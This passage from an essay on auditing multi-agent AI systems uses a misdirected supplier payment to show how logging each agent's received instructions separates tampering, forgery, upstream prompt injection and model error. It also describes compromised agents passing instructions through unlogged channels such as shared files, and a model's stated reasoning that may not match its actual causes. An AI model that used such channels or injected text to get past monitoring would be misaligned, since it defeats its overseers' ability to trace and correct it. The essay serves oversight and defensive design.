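The more reliable remedy is for someone else to keep a second record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends with an attachment. The agent keeps one log, the server that issues approvals keeps another, and the mail gateway keeps a third. For one email, all three logs agree that the approval came at 10:02:11 and that the gateway delivered the approved attachment to the approved recipient four seconds later. For another, the agent's log contains a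 confirmation from its chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the claim. For a third email, the server's log for that hour was lost, so the auditor can't tell whether a person approved it.

One email without an approval is enough to refute the firm's claim, but confirming it requires evidence that the records cover every email in the period. Unlike signatures and hash chains, the gateway's log provides that evidence, as long as every email has to pass through the gateway.

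For payments, the bank statement is already a record that neither the agents nor their operator can quietly change, and accountants have compared statements with ledgers for centuries. The comparison has to cover both payments missing from the agents' log and log entries with no matching payment. *Hearsay* (2026) applies both checks to agents, using a separate log of everything that passes between an agent's software and its model. It recommends having a program compare the records, because examiners given that log along with the agent's own record answered no better than those without the log.

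The bank statement covers only what reaches the bank. No outsider sees the reader's report to the planner or a cancellation that the planner sent, so the firm has to rely on its own gateway for those. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using attestation to show an auditor that the gateway runs unmodified code. They haven't built this, and it wouldn't reveal messages that bypass the gateway. Figuera suggests that chosen services send a signed receipt every few seconds, even when the agent is idle, so that a gap in the receipts becomes suspicious. He hasn't built that either, and an operator could block those receipts as well.

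A log can also mention an action without keeping enough detail to reconstruct it, a distinction *Auditable Agents* (2026) makes. An entry that reads "payment made", without the account number, counts as coverage but wouldn't help the finance manager.

Finally, an entry can be complete and unchanged but still false. When the reader passed on the supplier's claim that the right amount was $4,800, a perfect log would have preserved that claim exactly as the reader wrote it. *Hearsay* notes that most of what its examiners cited was the agent's own words, and the log could show only that the agent had produced them. Similarly, in Zhao's case, an auditor with all three records still can't tell what the person who clicked "confirm" understood or meant to approve.

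## Recording the instructions each agent received

The log may prove that the payments agent sent $1,800 to account Y. To prevent another such payment, the finance manager also has to know what instruction the agent was acting on. The argument for recording instructions as well as actions goes like this:

1. What an agent does depends on the text its model receives, as well as on the model itself.
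2. Several different histories can end in the same wrong payment.
3. Each of them calls for a different remedy.
4. So a log that contains only the payment can't tell the firm which remedy it needs.

A firm could apply every remedy at once after each wrong payment. It would have to revoke keys, take the queue offline, change the model and phone the supplier every time, and it still wouldn't know whether any of this had fixed the cause.

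The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which several agents approve payments together and the outcome is wrong. Because each agent made only part of the decision, it is hard to tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

### One payment with four possible causes

Suppose the supplier's real account is X, and the money went to Y.

| Cause | Planner sent | Payments agent received | Payments agent did | Remedy |
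|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration in transit | Pay X | Pay Y | Paid Y | Remove the intruder from the queue and repair the verification gate |
| Forgery | Nothing | Pay Y | Paid Y | Revoke the key that signed the order, or start requiring signatures |
| Injection upstream | Pay Y | Pay Y | Paid Y | Trace account Y back to the email that named it |
| The payments agent's own error | Pay X | Pay X | Paid Y | Change the model, or have ordinary code copy the account number |

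A log of actions contains only the fourth column, which is the same in every row.

The firm can tell all four cases apart if it adds both the planner's copy of what it sent and the received copy. With only the planner's copy, the first and last rows look alike, because the planner sent an order for account X in both. The firm might then replace a payments agent that works properly and leave the intruder in the queue. The received copy alone can't separate the first three rows, because it names account Y in all of them.

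A working gate would reject the altered order, so the first row should never end in a payment. But someone may have turned the gate off or configured it badly, so the log should not depend on the gate working. The log should also keep orders the gate rejects, since a rejected order for account Y may be the first sign of an intruder.

A valid signature on the received order rules out alteration. If the planner's log has no such order, the signing service's own list of requests can show whether the signature came from the service or from a stolen copy of the key.

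The third row doesn't show whether the planner ordered payment to Y because of an injected line in an email or made the mistake by itself. The firm can make the same comparison one step earlier, checking what the email reader reported against what the planner received and what it ordered. If the planner received X and ordered Y, the planner was at fault. If it received Y, the firm next checks the reader and the email. The firm therefore needs a record of what every agent received, not only what the last agent received.

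The gate is a better place for the firm to record the received copy than a gateway in front of the queue or the payments agent itself, because the gate sits after the queue and the agent's model can't edit the gate's entries. A gateway in front of the queue would record the order before the intruder changes it. The log would then show X received and Y paid, and the payments agent would appear to be at fault. If the payments agent writes the entry itself, a compromised agent can hide its own fault by logging an order it never received.

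### Making both ends sign for a message

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before there were language models. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system for computers whose owners may not trust one another. Each computer keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives. If the planner and the payments agent used it, an order would travel like this:

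1. The planner logs the order and sends it with a signed hash that covers its log up to that entry.
2. The payments agent checks the signature and discards the order if it is invalid.
3. The payments agent logs the order, together with the planner's signed hash.
4. It returns an acknowledgement with a signed hash of its own log.

Afterwards the planner can't deny sending the order, and the payments agent can't deny receiving it or claim that it named account Y. The payments agent also can't invent an order, because an entry for a received message must contain the sender's signed hash.

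If no acknowledgement arrives, the planner contacts the payments agent's witnesses, which are other computers assigned to check it. They treat the agent as suspected until it answers. This doesn't prove that the agent refused to answer, since a slow network can look the same.

The witnesses also audit the log. They start a fresh copy of the program from a saved state, feed it the recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones. A difference proves that the computer didn't run the program correctly, and anyone can repeat the check. In ordinary payment software, this would identify the case in the last row of the table, because replaying the order for X would produce a payment to X.

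For replay to work, Haeberlen and colleagues require programs to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. Agents usually don't meet that condition. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in context or changes in their surroundings. If an agent was ordered to pay X but its log shows a payment to Y, a witness can tell that the payment was wrong. But if the model pays X when the witness replays the order, the witness can't tell whether an intruder had replaced the program or the model had made a rare mistake.

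A witness can still replay the ordinary code around the model exactly, treating the model's answer as one more recorded input. The witness can then check that the gate correctly accepted the order and that the code sent the bank the payment specified in the model's answer.

For the model itself, an investigator can only compare how often it produces an output when given different inputs. Suppose the planner orders payment to Y in 96 of 100 reruns on the recorded input, but in none after the investigator deletes one line of the supplier's email. That would be strong evidence that the line caused the order, though not proof of what happened in the original run. The test requires the complete input and the same model, which its provider may have withdrawn.

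Two other limits of *PeerReview* apply equally to agents. It detects a fault only after the fault has affected somebody, and Haeberlen and colleagues say accountability alone isn't sufficient when the harm can't be undone, as when a cash machine gives out money. They also say it is hard to check what a computer reports about the outside world. In their example, a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, and only another station or a satellite image could show the error. Similarly, an agent's report of what an email said is hard to check unless the log has a copy of the email from the mail server.

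The overhead of the strictest version grows with the square of the number of computers. This limits it to systems of a few hundred computers, which is enough for three agents.

### How well investigators find the agent at fault

Even with a good log, somebody has to work out which entry shows the mistake that caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how hard this is in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems of agents. In each run, experts marked the agent at fault and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84.3 hours on this, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

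The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, when it read the whole log at once, and the right step most often, in 14.2% of cases, when it read one step at a time. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes both figures to a single "best method". When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it named the right step in only about 9% of cases, which is worse than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing. In the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at naming the step fell to nearly zero.

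Those logs contained what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 184 failures and judged that in at least 21% of them, nobody could reliably assign the fault from outputs alone. They then recorded 220 new failures in three systems, including the full input to every step, and tested how much worse an investigating model did when they withheld parts of the record. The metadata in the table describe the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the design of the system.

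| What the investigating model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither inputs nor metadata | 54% | 17% |

This is the best direct evidence for recording what agents receive, but the effect is smaller than the paper's headline improvement of "up to 76%", which is the relative gain from the last row to the first. When only the inputs are added, the model still finds the right step in just 30% of cases, up from 19%.

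Chen and colleagues also let the investigating model rerun individual steps to check its conclusions. This raised its accuracy only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3% in identifying the step and from 65.9% to 66.7% in identifying the agent. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems, where the model identified 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% in the last third. An injected email to the accounts department could therefore be hard to trace, because it does its damage at the very start.

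Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the cause. Chen and colleagues assign fault for an agent's error to a later agent if that agent was supposed to catch it. If the planner were responsible for comparing invoices with purchase orders, they would blame it, not the reader agent, for the supplier's false $4,800. Other experts might reasonably disagree, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a benchmark with several expert perspectives on each failure instead of a single correct answer.

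Newer models haven't solved the problem. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six of them on long runs. On software engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of cases and came within three steps in 48.7%. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 26.8% and 45.8%. Coming within three steps is often enough for a person who can read the surrounding entries.

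Some results from 2026 look much better. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of the Who&When Pro benchmark because models already find nearly all the errors in them. According to *CatchBench* (2026), that benchmark contains 12,326 runs in which researchers inserted the errors. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that can reveal an error without any real checking. In another benchmark, a simple program that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, because it did better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones. High scores on inserted errors may therefore be weak evidence of how well models would detect an attack, since the attacker will try to leave no such cues.

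*POIROT* (2026) has a system's agents investigate the system's failures. In one set of tests, the share of correct answers ranged from 33.3% to 66.7%, depending on the model and the method. This approach is risky if an attacker may have compromised one of the agents, because that agent would help decide who was to blame.

The sent and received columns are more useful than the accuracy figures from these experiments suggest. An investigating model has to judge from the text where a run went wrong, but most of the comparison in the accounts department takes no judgement. A short program can check whether the planner's order matches the received one, and whether the account in the received order matches the account in the payment. These checks identify alteration, forgery and the payments agent's own error. Only injection requires someone to read the messages and decide whether the planner had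 good reason to name account Y.

### Instructions that arrive by another route

The comparison gives the wrong answer if an instruction reaches the agent through an unlogged channel. Suppose the planner's order names account X, but the payments agent also reads a shared file where another agent has written "this supplier has moved to account Y". The log of the official channel shows that the agent was told to pay X and paid Y. That matches the last row of the table, so the firm blames the payments agent's model and never checks the file.

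The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a compromised agent may operate through hidden channels, and that tools may act outside the part of the system the operator monitors. Agents can also pass messages without a hidden channel, through any file, database or web page that one agent can write to and another can read, whether or not the firm intended it for that use.

The firm can close this gap by logging at the model instead of the channel. Whatever route text takes, it has to enter the model's input before it can affect what the model does. Chen and colleagues collected their records with a program between the agents and the model that copied every request and response and the tool activity that followed. They didn't have to modify the agents. In the accounts department, the payments agent's log would then show the note in the shared file as the result of a file-reading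 tool, and the other agent's log would show the tool call that wrote the note.

If an agent reached a different model without going through the logging program, the program would not record their exchange. The firm can prevent this by blocking the agents' other network connections.

### What to record

A log built on this principle needs to record more than the text of the instruction. Each item below answers a question that the others don't.

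| Item | Question it settles |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Had someone changed the agent's instructions before the payment? |
| Messages as delivered, with their signatures | Did the order change on the way, and whose key signed it? |
| Retrieved text and tool results | Did account Y come from an email, a file or a database? |
| Model version and settings | Can an investigator rerun the step on the same model? |
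| Permissions in force at that moment | Should the gate have refused the order? |
| The model's output and the call to the bank | Did the software change what the model had chosen? |

The agencies recommend logging which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved, and every change to identities and privileges. The log has to include the permissions in force at the time, because they may change before anyone investigates.

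There is less agreement on whether to record the model's reasoning. The agencies recommend monitoring it, while the Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues leaves it out. Where the provider allows it, recording the reasoning may be useful, for instance if it mentions that the account number has changed. But the stated reasons aren't always the ones that determined the model's action, so they can suggest where to look but can't replace the record of what the model received.

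### Privacy, secrets and volume

A complete record of what the agents received would contain the firm's incoming mail, its suppliers' bank details and any passwords sent by email, which would make the log itself a target for attackers.

One option is to store only hashes. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format that forbids raw inputs and outputs. A firm that needs the raw text has to keep it in a separate system with its own access controls. This separation is sensible, but hashes alone don't reveal what a message said. By comparing hashes of the sent and received orders, the finance manager could tell that the orders differ, but not that someone had replaced X with Y, and she couldn't read the line in the email that misled the planner.

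Someone who steals the log may also be able to recover a short text from its hash by guessing. If the thief knows how the firm words its orders but not the supplier's eight-digit account number, an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possible orders within minutes and find the one that matches. A long random value in the text prevents this. The one-time number in the firm's signed orders serves this purpose, as long as the log doesn't also store that number unencrypted. Emails don't contain such a number, so the logging program should add a random value before hashing them.

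The firm therefore needs to store the text as well, encrypted and separate from the hash chain. It can then delete a supplier's email, for example when someone has a legal right to have their data erased, without breaking the chain, because the chain covers only the hash.

Sharif instead has the firm replace the whole record with a "tombstone", which gives the time of the deletion, the reason for it and the old record's hash, so that a checking program can accept the break in the chain. The tombstone shows that a record was deleted, but not that the deletion was justified. An administrator could cite "right to erasure" to delete the one record that incriminates him, so a second person should have to sign each tombstone.

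Passwords and access keys need stricter treatment, since anyone who reads them can use them. Like signing keys, they should never enter the model's input. If some do, the logging program can replace anything that looks like a credential with a marker. It will miss some, so access to the recorded text should require a second person's approval and be logged.

A firm can keep every input in full using much less storage than the inputs' total size. Sharif estimates that 10,000 records a day take up 10 to 20 megabytes, or 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, but those records contain hashes, not text. If each call sends the model 80 kilobytes, the full inputs for 10,000 calls come to 800 megabytes a day, or about 290 gigabytes a year. Most of that is repetition, because each call resends the system prompt and the earlier conversation. The firm can store each distinct piece of text once and have each entry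 list the hashes of its pieces in order, which lets an investigator rebuild the exact input.

The firm also doesn't have to keep everything forever. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months at least, because evidence of a fault may turn up late. Sharif recommends twelve months for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and six for others. For payments, it would make sense to keep the text until the auditors have approved that year's accounts, and only the hashes after that. Once the text is gone, the firm can still use the hashes to verify a copy that someone else produces, but it can't investigate without one.

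### Whether any rule requires it

Sharif submitted his format as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The format defines seven types of record: tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, escalations to a person, errors, and events such as the start of a session. It has no record type for the instructions an agent receives.

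When the planner orders a payment, its log gets a delegation record with a hash of the task as sent. The payments agent can also log a hash of its own input, but this is optional, and the two hashes might differ even if nobody had changed the order. The draft defines the second as a hash of the input provided for the action, which could include the system prompt and earlier messages as well as the order.

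In the draft's own example, a payment agent transfers £500 and its log has six records. The first shows that an "api_request" started the session, and later ones show a sanctions check, a decision to approve and the transfer. None of them identifies who made the request or what it asked for. If the £500 had gone to the wrong account, investigators could not tell from this log which of the four causes was responsible.

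Article 12 of the EU AI Act is binding law, but less specific. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its release and monitoring how it operates. The article doesn't mention instructions from other agents, but a regulator could argue that it covers them, since it is hard to trace a decision without them. Sharif treats a list of minimum log contents, including certain input data, as applying to high-risk systems generally. In the law as adopted, that list covers only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

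Sharif expected the Act to apply in full from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Paying suppliers isn't one of the listed uses, so Article 12 probably wouldn't apply to the accounts department even then.

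| | Does it require a record of received instructions? | How long to keep logs | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif's draft | No; a hash of the input is optional | 12 months for high-risk systems, 6 for others | None; the draft's expiry date was 29 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Not expressly | At least 6 months | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| Joint guidance of the six agencies | Largely; it asks for unified logs of all exchanges between agents | Not stated | Voluntary |

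The joint guidance comes closest, although a log of all exchanges could still contain only the senders' copies. For now, a firm that wants a record of what each agent received has to specify it in its own design or in its contract with the agents' supplier.
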